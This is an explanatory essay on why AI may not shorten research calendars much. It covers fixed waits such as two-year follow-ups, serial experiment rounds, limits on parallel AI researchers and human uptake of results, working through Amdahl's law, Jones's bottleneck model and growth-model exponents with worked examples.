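# Research that AI cannot hurry: fixed waits, studies of people, and the time humans need to act on results

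## What does it mean to compress research with AI, and what might not compress?

Research takes time because people have to read earlier findings, design a study, write code, analyse data and write up the result. They often also have to wait, because the thing they are studying unfolds at its own pace. Artificial intelligence (AI) already speeds up the work and may soon do much of it many times faster than people can, but its effect on the waiting is much less clear.

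A hypothetical study might follow a thousand people for two years to find out whether daily conversation with a chatbot leaves them more or less lonely. An AI system can analyse the answers in minutes, where a research team might have needed months, but it cannot shorten the two years of follow-up.

Compressing research means getting the same result in less calendar time, which is time as it passes in the world rather than hours of work done. In the chatbot study, the two-year follow-up is a fixed wait, meaning the part of a project's calendar time that more or faster thinking does not shorten. The reading, coding, analysis and writing around it are compressible work, because AI labour can speed them up. A longitudinal study measures the same people or systems repeatedly over time. The wait in such a study is deliberate, because the finding is the change between one measurement and the next.

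Extra workers, whether people or AI systems, help most with parallel steps, which different workers can do at the same time. For example, a hundred workers can sort a hundred batches of interview transcripts at once. Extra workers help much less with serial steps, which must happen in order. Researchers can't plan a second experiment around the result of the first until they have that result. A finished result also changes little until people check, understand, trust and act on it. These steps, together called uptake, take calendar time too.

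### How much research AI does in late 2026

The most direct figures on compressing research with AI come from AI companies describing their own research. AI research is a favourable case because it happens largely on computers, so an AI system can work on most of the steps directly, which it cannot do in a field trial.

The change is clearest in coding. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in March 2026 that experiments that used to take a week of coding now take AI a weekend, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He would not yet let it design a whole complex system. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that went into its software by May 2026. The same post distinguishes three kinds of work: carrying out a task someone else specified, working out how to reach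 a goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. Outsiders cannot tell from a high share of code who chooses the problems.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and reached AL5 for none of it, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic concedes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to grade AI work carries its own risk, as Business Today noted in *Anthropic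 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its research organisation now logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June the agents' effort was still below the human total. The agents rarely do high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind counts like these because research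 has many potential bottlenecks.

On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, followed with an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had extensive access to the company's private data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the R&D probably explains most of the gain. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

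Outsiders will find the estimate hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that the redactions cover the analysis of various bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging what does not compress.

A single coding job shrinks from a week to a weekend, agents log three times the hours of the staff, and the whole enterprise moves perhaps twice as fast. These numbers come from different companies and measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. They do fit a pattern at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process set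 the pace once the other parts speed up. Code review is uptake on a small scale, since a person has to understand code that was written within minutes.

AI research also has fairly short waits, so a doubling of its pace gives little reason to expect the same in research whose main step is a two-year follow-up.

### Five limits on what intelligence can speed up

Economists ask how much an extra unit of labour or capital adds when the other inputs stay the same. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asked the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to know what the planes would be in a world full of AI. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His list of what would still hold them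 up, which he calls a guess, has five entries:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and hardware and communication with people take time as well. Many experiments also have to happen in sequence, each building on the last, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no added intelligence reduces.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Smarter physicists would face the same shortage, though they might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.
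- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in them than present computers can.
- Constraints from humans. Legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments all slow change down, and an AI with good values would not simply override them.
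- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs some minimum of energy.

Amodei thinks most of these limits will weaken with time. They heavily constrain intelligence at first, but it increasingly "routes around" them, except for physical laws. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build the instrument that collects the missing data, or improve the clinical trial system. Forecasts therefore need to estimate how long each workaround will take to become available.

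For biology, he estimates a speedup of at least ten times, or 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, because many discoveries do not depend on one another and teams could pursue them in parallel. But he doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because each experiment takes time and researchers need some minimum number of successive rounds to learn what they cannot deduce. If he is right, more intelligence would produce many more results per decade, but each result would still have to wait for its experiments.

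Part of the argument for the factor of ten is historical. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. The delay seems to have come from a shortage of insight. This argument works well for inventing tools, but less well for questions about what happens to people over two years.

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because measuring a small benefit takes a huge study. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. But a large effect shortens a trial only if it shows up early. Ageing plays out over decades, and Amodei singles it out as a case where researchers need a faster way to learn whether a treatment works.

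### Leaving questions for later AI

If AI is going to do compressible research much faster, there is a case for deferring that research until AI systems can do more of it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this argument for some cases in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and their example of work to defer is the manual search for drug candidates. If AI soon transforms drug discovery, extra manual searching today matters only until then, because the AI's output will far exceed what that searching added.

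MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the general version of this idea, which is to first build an AI far more capable than people that reliably does what they intend (an "aligned superintelligence"), then hand it nearly all the remaining problems. Some challenges arrive before the AI that could handle them. For example, a small group might use AI of middling ability to seize a country, and would then also control the better AI that came later.

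Other opportunities close early. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and the two authors thought major new agreements on outer space were likely by around 2027. The last significant space agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rivals may also be willing to share power only before they know who will win. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once it has won, it has no reason to sign a deal to share them.

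Time lags are the exception that bears most directly on slow research. Some things take years between the start and the point of usefulness, and a smarter helper may not shorten those years by much. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with treaties and new institutions, whose negotiation superintelligence would not necessarily speed up dramatically. (The claim is a hedged one, and elsewhere they imagine AI diplomats brokering deals that people could not reach unaided.)

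Education is another of their cases. If people stay in charge after superintelligence arrives, they will make enormous decisions based on what they already know and believe, and they may be unable to learn fast enough once events are moving. Whether they keep up could depend on whether they spent time learning beforehand. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, and replacing them can take months or longer, so whoever holds power at a critical moment will have been chosen well before it. Adopting AI advice also takes time. Procurement rules and privacy concerns can keep officials from using the best systems, and officials who do have access may need time to trust the advice.

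The same paper includes a thought experiment in which technology advances ten times faster while people stay as they are. This is like the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving on schedule, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If all of history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been different and much riskier.

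Later AI can quickly repeat years of manual searching for a drug, which makes the early effort redundant, but it cannot go back and open the treaty talks or enrol a study's participants two years sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their examples of lags mostly from politics, but a long follow-up is the same kind of lag.

Suppose an AI system able to do all the analysis arrives in January 2029, and a government has to decide about chatbots in January 2030. A two-year study that enrolled its participants in 2027 would be ready in time, but one that waited for the AI would report in 2031 at the earliest. To inform the decision, the study had to start by January 2028, a year before the AI arrived.

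A long wait alone is not a reason to start work now, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. And if a two-year study of people using a product starts early, nobody may be using that product by the time the study ends.

### What the researcher is waiting for

Amodei's list groups limits by what holds intelligence back. Someone planning a study needs to group them by what delays the study, because different delays have different remedies.

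Sometimes research has to wait for things to happen in the world. Bacteria have to grow, a factory has to install its machines, or enough rare accidents have to happen to count. Better instruments can sometimes shorten the wait. So can observing more places at once, because a hundred factories will have enough accidents to count sooner than one will.

Studying people brings its own delays. Researchers have to find participants, obtain their consent and measure them more than once, and habits, skills and moods may take weeks or years to change. Researchers cannot speed people up the way an engineer can run a simulation at ten times normal speed. Adding participants makes a result more precise, but observing a thousand people for one month does not show what happens to them in the second year.

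Human uptake starts once results are written up. It is limited by how much attention reviewers, managers and officials can give the results and how confident they are in them, and producing results faster can lengthen their queue. AI can summarise and check findings for them, but someone then has to decide whether to trust the summary.

The delays in the chatbot study come one after another. The company has to release the product, participants have to use it for two years, and then a regulator has to read the finding, believe it and write a rule.

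## How much can AI shorten a project that contains a fixed wait?

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, give a simple formula for how long a project with a fixed wait takes:

total time = (compressible work ÷ acceleration factor) + fixed wait

The acceleration factor is how many times faster people finish compressible work with AI than without it. At a factor of five, ten months of such work takes two months.

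Their worked example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of thinking, from reading and planning to analysis and publication. The other 12 months are laboratory work, including 3 months of biological time, such as the time cells need to grow. The researchers assume that a future AI that can also run laboratory robots would make thinking 100 times faster and laboratory work, apart from the biological time, 25 times faster. Thinking would then take 0.24 months, and the other 9 months of laboratory work would take 0.36 months. With the 3 months of biological time, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenth of its original length. The fixed wait would make up 83% of the project, up from 8%.

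Suppose the fixed wait is 24 months, as in the chatbot study, and everything else stays the same. The project takes 57 months without AI and 24.6 months with it. This makes it 2.3 times faster, compared with ten times for the original project using the same AI. The table applies the formula to both projects at several levels of AI.

| Factor for thinking / laboratory work | Project with a 3-month wait | Project with a 24-month wait |
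|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 months | 57 months |
| 2 / 2 | 19.5 months (1.8×) | 40.5 months (1.4×) |
| 10 / 5 | 7.2 months (5×) | 28.2 months (2.0×) |
| 100 / 25 | 3.6 months (10×) | 24.6 months (2.3×) |
| Unlimited | 3 months (12×) | 24 months (2.4×) |

When a project contains a long wait, better AI soon stops making much difference. If AI speeds up work by factors of 100 and 25, the remaining work takes about 18 days, so cutting one month from the follow-up would save more time than making the AI infinitely fast.

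A long wait also makes the forecast less sensitive to how good AI gets. If the true factors are 10 and 5 rather than 100 and 25, both projects take 3.6 months longer. That doubles the length of the project with the short wait but adds only 15% to the one with the long wait.

### Where the acceleration factors come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues took their factors from a review of published claims, which found 20 factors in 16 publications. Eight are for thinking and twelve for physical work.

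The eight speedups for thinking fall into two clusters. Five are 3 or lower and come mostly from people using AI as an assistant. Consultants worked 1.3 times faster, professional writers 1.7 times and programmers 2.2 times (the last figure is from GitHub's own report on its coding assistant). The other three run from 130 to 225 (using the middle of each reported range) and come from AI systems that did a whole job alone. One of these, PaperQA2, wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in 8 minutes each, while human editors report spending 10 to 40 hours on an article. Another took 5 minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples, a job for which two bioinformatics facilities quote 10 to 12 hours.

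None of the speed-up factors for thinking falls between 3 and 130, so the assumed 100 is well above the low factors and below the high ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues call their choice conservative because the high factors start at 130. That seems fair for narrow tasks like the ones these systems did. It is much less clear for 24 months of mixed work in which somebody also has to choose the question, notice that an approach is failing and get the co-authors to agree.

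The twelve physical factors come from fewer than twelve experiments. One protein-engineering project supplies three of them. The first is based on the six months its robots actually took, partly because of shipping delays, to do work that normally takes six to twelve. The other two are the researchers' estimates of what would be possible with better planning (3 to 6 times faster) and with robots running continuously (about 15 to 50 times faster).

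A company that runs a robotic laboratory for remote customers claims to produce publication-quality data 90 times faster, yet it reports that the time its customers take to publish falls only from about two years to one. Both numbers come from the company's internal data, so I would not put much weight on either, but I would expect a gap like this when one task speeds up and the rest of the project does not.

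The worked example also has no separate entry for delays caused by people. It counts ethics approval and publication as thinking, so both speed up a hundredfold. But peer review took 17 weeks in one study the review cites, and reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. At that speed, an AI could do the six hours of work in under four minutes, but the paper would still spend most of the 17 weeks in a queue. Until journals change how they handle papers, most of that time should count as part of the fixed wait.

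### What eight biomedical researchers thought of the factors

Hebenstreit and colleagues also showed their factors to eight senior biomedical researchers, each of whom had led or coordinated a project that led to a paper in a high-impact journal. The researchers judged whether the factors would have been plausible for their own project if everyone involved, including ethics committees and journal editors, had had access to very powerful AI.

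Most thought the factors for generating hypotheses, designing experiments and running them were too high. All seven who answered about designing experiments said so, as did seven of the eight who answered about each of the other two tasks. They were more open to large gains in administration. Only one of seven thought a factor of 100 was too high for ethics approval, and two of eight thought so for preparing the manuscript.

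The eight researchers then rated twelve possible limits on the speed-up. Assimilation by the scientific community, meaning how fast scientists can absorb and adapt to the new tools, was the only one they all rated as at least moderate, and six called it major or crucial. Ratings of biological and physical time limits ranged from insignificant to crucial, probably because the projects differed so much. One project required blood samples from 200 people, and another required measuring an effect three months after the intervention.

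Eight people are too few to represent a field. Even if they had been a random sample, agreement by seven of the eight would give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to nearly 100% for the share of all researchers who agree. The sample was not random, because the team approached authors from a handful of journals. Respondents also saw the proposed factor before judging it, and it is unclear whether those who answered "too high" would have accepted 50 or only 5. They know laboratories well, but that does not make them good at forecasting AI, and one of them expected to be wrong about most of the predictions.

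The survey is better evidence about how long projects took, because the researchers were recalling their own. Those projects averaged 72 months, twice the length of the worked example, including about 16 months for ethics approval and publication. If AI did everything else instantly but those two steps stayed at their present pace, the average project would run only about 4.5 times faster.

### Amdahl's law

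The total-time formula is a form of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share between them. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the usual formula:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − P) + P/N)

P is the share of the work that can run in parallel, and N is the number of processors. For a research project, P is the share of the time that AI can shorten, and N is how many times faster AI makes that part. As N grows, P/N approaches zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − P). In the 57-month project, P is 33/57, or 58%, which gives the ceiling of 2.4 in the table.

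*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing a candidate design and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole process runs only 1.235 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.25.

The law in this form assumes that the steps follow one another, but in real projects they overlap. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that a faster step may save no time if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review. Writing analysis code faster may also save no time if researchers can do it during a long follow-up, while the participants are still using the chatbot. If 12 of the 24 months of thinking fit inside the two-year wait, the project takes 45 months without AI rather than 57. With AI it still takes more than 24, so the speed-up drops from 2.3 to 1.8.

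Amdahl's law also assumes that P stays the same, but AI may change it. According to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a project can finish sooner if it uses extra computation to choose which compute-intensive simulations to run, because it then needs fewer of them. Similarly, a biologist who chooses experiments better might need one round of growing cells instead of two, which shortens the total wait even though the cells grow no faster. Better choices do not shorten the chatbot study this way, because it has only one round.

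Another way to use faster workers is to take on more work. This is the idea behind Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law. Given enough money and participants, a team whose AI does nearly all the analysis might run twenty studies at once instead of one. If each study has to run for two years, the team would answer more questions in that time but would still wait at least two years for each answer.

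### Jones's model of research as linked tasks

Amdahl's law covers one project with a given split between fast and slow parts. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, uses a more general model in which research consists of many complementary tasks, so brilliant data analysis does not make up for a badly run experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he uses the model to calculate how much faster some outcome, such as survival with a heart condition, would improve for the same research budget.

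In simplified form, the model is:

progress = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task. The bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), sets how strongly the weakest tasks limit overall output. At θ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, so a large gain on one task can make up for poor results on the others. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. As θ falls towards minus infinity, overall output approaches that of the weakest task.

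The average speed of a round trip by the same route is the harmonic mean of the speeds out and back. Someone who walks to a village and then gets home instantly only doubles their average speed compared with walking both ways, because the walk there takes just as long. Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts in the same way, so Jones treats it as a case of θ = −1.

To see what AI could add at θ = −1, start with the budget. About two-thirds of R&D spending goes on people, and Jones assigns the remaining third to tasks that machines already do. Now let the machines become infinitely good at those tasks. Two things happen:

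- The machine tasks stop holding back the average. With θ = −1, progress is 1 divided by the average of 1/r, so each task adds a drag of 1/r. If the team has divided its budget as well as possible, a task's share of the drag equals its share of the spending. Removing the machines' third leaves two-thirds of the drag, which multiplies progress by 1.5.
- The machine tasks stop costing anything. The whole budget can go to the human tasks, which get 1.5 times as much money as before. This multiplies progress by 1.5 again.

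Together they give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the progress. In general, when θ = −1, the progress multiplier is 1/s², where s is the share of the original spending that went on tasks people still do.

If AI also takes over 25% of the human tasks and is infinitely good at them, people keep 75% of their original two-thirds, which is one half. Progress then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1/2)², or 4. If AI takes over 90%, people keep a tenth of two-thirds, or one-fifteenth, and progress rises by a factor of 225. Both figures are upper limits, since no real AI is infinitely good.

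Even a gain of 2.25 is optimistic, because it assumes that telescopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings become infinitely productive along with the computers. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, the gain falls to 1.44.

In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. At θ = −1, progress increases tenfold only if AI takes over roughly half of the human tasks, however well it does them. If it takes over 60%, it also has to make machines about 100 times more productive, but if it takes over 80%, a tenfold improvement is enough.

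### Does the model apply to a long wait?

Jones measures progress per dollar, but a fixed wait takes calendar time. In each of his cases, the gain is the product of two equal factors, one of which comes from moving money to the tasks that people still do. Money can pay for more technicians or a larger sample, but it cannot shorten a two-year follow-up. Without the extra money, the gains fall from 2.25, 4 and 225 to 1.5, 2 and 15.

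Amdahl's law gives the same three numbers, but only if each task's share of the budget equals its share of the time. In a long study, following people with a monthly questionnaire might take 5% of the budget but 80% of the time. Such a cheap task would be a small obstacle in Jones's model, even though it would determine when the study ends. The 225-fold gain therefore does not mean that a three-year study could finish in five days.

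The value of −1 is also uncertain. It comes from earlier work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who compared the impact of work by teams of scientists and inventors with the team members' citation records. A team's impact was typically near the harmonic average of its members' records, so the less-cited members predicted it better than the highly cited ones did, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019). Jones acknowledges that this is evidence about how people complement other people, and argues that the same principles apply to machines. That may be right, but a slow experiment is a rather different obstacle from a weak co-author.

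He also argues, more informally, that inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This suggests that bottlenecks are strong, but it doesn't show that θ is exactly −1.

The exact value of θ matters most for the largest gains. With θ at −0.5, Jones's three cases come to about 3.4, 8 and 3,375. With θ at −2, they come to 1.8, 2.8 and 58. The estimate for better machines on existing tasks is fairly stable, but the estimate for automating 90% of human tasks could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

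Such a parameter is difficult to measure directly. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations from four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power in AI research. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when one can largely stand in for the other and 0 when progress needs both in fixed proportion. (Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to 0.5.) The estimate was 2.58 when they counted total computing power, but −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether computing power is a bottleneck.

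*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes an intermediate case, θ = 0, in which more thinking always produces more progress, with diminishing returns but no ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse do allow for fixed lags of a few years before extra AI research effort leads to new technology.

New methods could also change which tasks a project requires. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model of AI research, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. But new tools can create work for people too. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, while people still did a large share of the important tasks.

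A new method might remove the slow task, for example by replacing experiments on living cells with computer simulations. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out this possibility, though they accept that it could shorten their 3 months of biological time. Their 3.6 months is therefore an estimate for today's methods done faster.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) shows that past experience is mixed. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation. According to the paper, AI could also make a wait longer. If it finds treatments that each suit a narrower group of patients, every trial has fewer people to recruit from and may need more time to find enough of them.

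## Can steps that depend on one another be sped up?

The chatbot study has one long wait. Many other projects have a series of shorter ones, because researchers need the result of each experiment to plan the next. People often say such projects are limited by "serial time", but they use the phrase to mean two different things.

Some thinking has to happen in order. A mathematician cannot write the last step of a proof before finding the earlier results it rests on, so adding colleagues helps little. An AI that thinks 100 times faster goes through the same steps in the same order in a hundredth of the time.

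In other projects, the experiments have to happen in order. Suppose a chemist needs the result of each test to choose the next compound, and each test takes three months. Faster thinking shortens the time between tests, but not the tests themselves.

### Fewer rounds

Suppose a project needs five rounds of experiment, each with one month of thinking and a three-month wait for the result. Its length is:

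total time = rounds × (thinking per round ÷ acceleration factor + wait per round)

At human speed the project takes 20 months. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts this to about 15 months, nearly all of it waiting. If the AI also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only two rounds, the project takes about 6 months.

| | Five rounds | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at human speed | 20 months | 8 months |
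| Thinking 100 times faster | 15 months | 6 months |

People who chose experiments that well would finish in eight months at their ordinary speed, well ahead of the fast AI that needs five rounds. Faster thinking can save at most five months here, because the thinking takes only five months in total, while each round avoided saves at least three months.

A researcher can avoid a round by predicting its result, by answering two questions with one experiment, or by recognising a dead end before testing it. But some results are unpredictable, so Amodei expects a minimum number of rounds to remain.

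AI researchers often call the ability to pick good experiments "research taste". Many of those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected that coming up with research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. If they are right, picking good experiments, the skill that saves the most time, will be the one AI takes longest to learn.

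Some evidence suggests that AI is acquiring research taste. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems in some situations are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems against human experts on research taste, estimates that the skill doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. When the researchers used this rate in an existing forecasting model, in place of about 8 points per doubling, the share of simulations in which better taste alone made AI research keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

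*TasteVal* is only indirect evidence about rounds, because it concerns progress per unit of computing power used for experiments. A team that runs only the ten most useful of thirty experiments saves computing power, but saves no time if all thirty would have run at the same time.

### Running rounds side by side

If a team can list the possible next experiments in advance, it can start all of them before it knows which one it needs, then keep the result that turns out to matter.

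Suppose each experiment in the five-round project has three possible results, and each result calls for a different follow-up. To run two rounds together, the team starts the first experiment and all three follow-ups, running four experiments in one three-month wait. The more rounds it combines, the faster the number of experiments grows.

| How the team groups the five rounds | Total waiting | Experiments |
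|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 15 months | 5 |
| Two, two and one | 9 months | 9 |
| Three and two | 6 months | 17 |
| All five at once | 3 months | 121 |

Saving the first six months took four extra experiments, which many teams could run. Saving the last three months took 104. Better judgement helps here too. If an AI could rule out one of the three possible results in each round, running all five rounds at once would take 31 experiments instead of 121.

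Sometimes rounds of experiments cannot be run at the same time, however much money is spent. The second experiment may need something that only the first one produces, such as a line of cells or a trained AI model. In other cases the first result is so surprising that nobody had planned the experiment that follows from it.

Starting every possible experiment at once is also unworkable when there are too many. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) considers an AI model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, a device that held every possible version of the model would be so big that light could not cross it within the age of the universe.

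### A thousand copies of one researcher

Trammell works at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. His analysis is mainly about the number of researchers. Once AI can do research, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow, but a thousand copies would probably make less than a thousand times the progress.

A second identical factory doubles the output of cars, but a second copy of an idea, such as a blueprint, is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results. Copies of one AI may be especially likely to duplicate work because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

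Unlike a new human researcher, a new AI copy starts with all the knowledge the other copies have, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once.

Economists put the effect of extra researchers into a growth model. The version in the notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is:

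growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and the exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers make technology grow a thousand times faster. If λ is ¾, a value that appears in the same notes, technology grows 178 times faster, and if λ is ½, it grows only 32 times faster.

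Estimates of λ for AI research are poor. Chan and colleagues get 1.40 by averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's earlier results for three areas of AI. At that value, a thousand copies would make nearly 16,000 times more progress than one copy would, which is hard to believe when workers partly duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill estimated the size of the workforce by counting authors of published papers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

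Trammell objects to the formula itself because it implies that, with any positive λ, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this within ten minutes, because they would have to try out improvements and would probably need several rounds of testing.

He therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at the same time would count, and so would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any moment, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all. What happens after full automation depends on how fast those means improve:

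- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates as in the usual model.
- If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, progress also accelerates, though more gradually.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell thinks past growth rates are weak evidence, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period and looking for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

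MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a milder version of the same worry in a note. A fast-growing population of AI researchers might take the easily divided tasks first, so that each new batch adds less than the last.

### When each copy also thinks faster

A thousand copies at human speed and one copy at a thousand times human speed do the same amount of thinking per day, but they suit different problems. Suppose a problem needs ten steps of reasoning in strict order, each of which takes a person a month. The thousand copies need ten months, because they can work on only one step at a time. The single fast copy needs about seven hours and doesn't have to coordinate with others.

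If λ is ¾, a hundred copies that each think ten times faster would make up to 316 times the progress of one ordinary researcher, compared with 178 times for a thousand copies at ordinary speed. The higher figure requires experiments to run ten times faster too. Otherwise, the fast copies would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Even experiments run entirely on computers may stay slow, because parts of them consist of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. Trammell calls this "serial depth". With more computers, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs something like faster chips to shorten each one.

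Growth models that only count workers can leave out the benefit of better judgement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likens making AI run on less computing power to population growth, because the same computers can then support more AI researchers. Making each researcher more capable adds no labour by itself. But in the five-round project, a single researcher with good enough judgement to finish in two rounds saves nine months of waiting.

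### Training runs

AI research also involves waiting, because large models take a long time to train. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, and Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more. They call training runs the most significant time-intensive process in the field but say that direct evidence on how far such processes could limit progress is lacking.

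Their own calculation, which covers AI research after full automation and includes no such waits, gives a sense of the possible effect. In it, training efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. The third doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

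If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17. Progress would also level off at 1.5 times its starting speed and never reach ten times.

Companies probably would not need a new training run for every doubling. A single run can include several improvements at once, and developers can improve a finished model with shorter, additional training. As training becomes more efficient, a model of a given ability also takes less time to train. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much these workarounds can help.

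### Is safety research more serial than other AI research?

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the bottleneck in alignment research (making AI reliably do what people intend) is serial labour, work whose steps must be done one after another. He was responding to researchers who justify helping to make AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more.

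He imagines a field that needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, none of which can be sped up. The field therefore needs at least 25 years, however many people join. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, is 26 years away, the field has just enough time. Research that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal because it leaves only 24 years, even if it also completes all 900 years of the parallel work.

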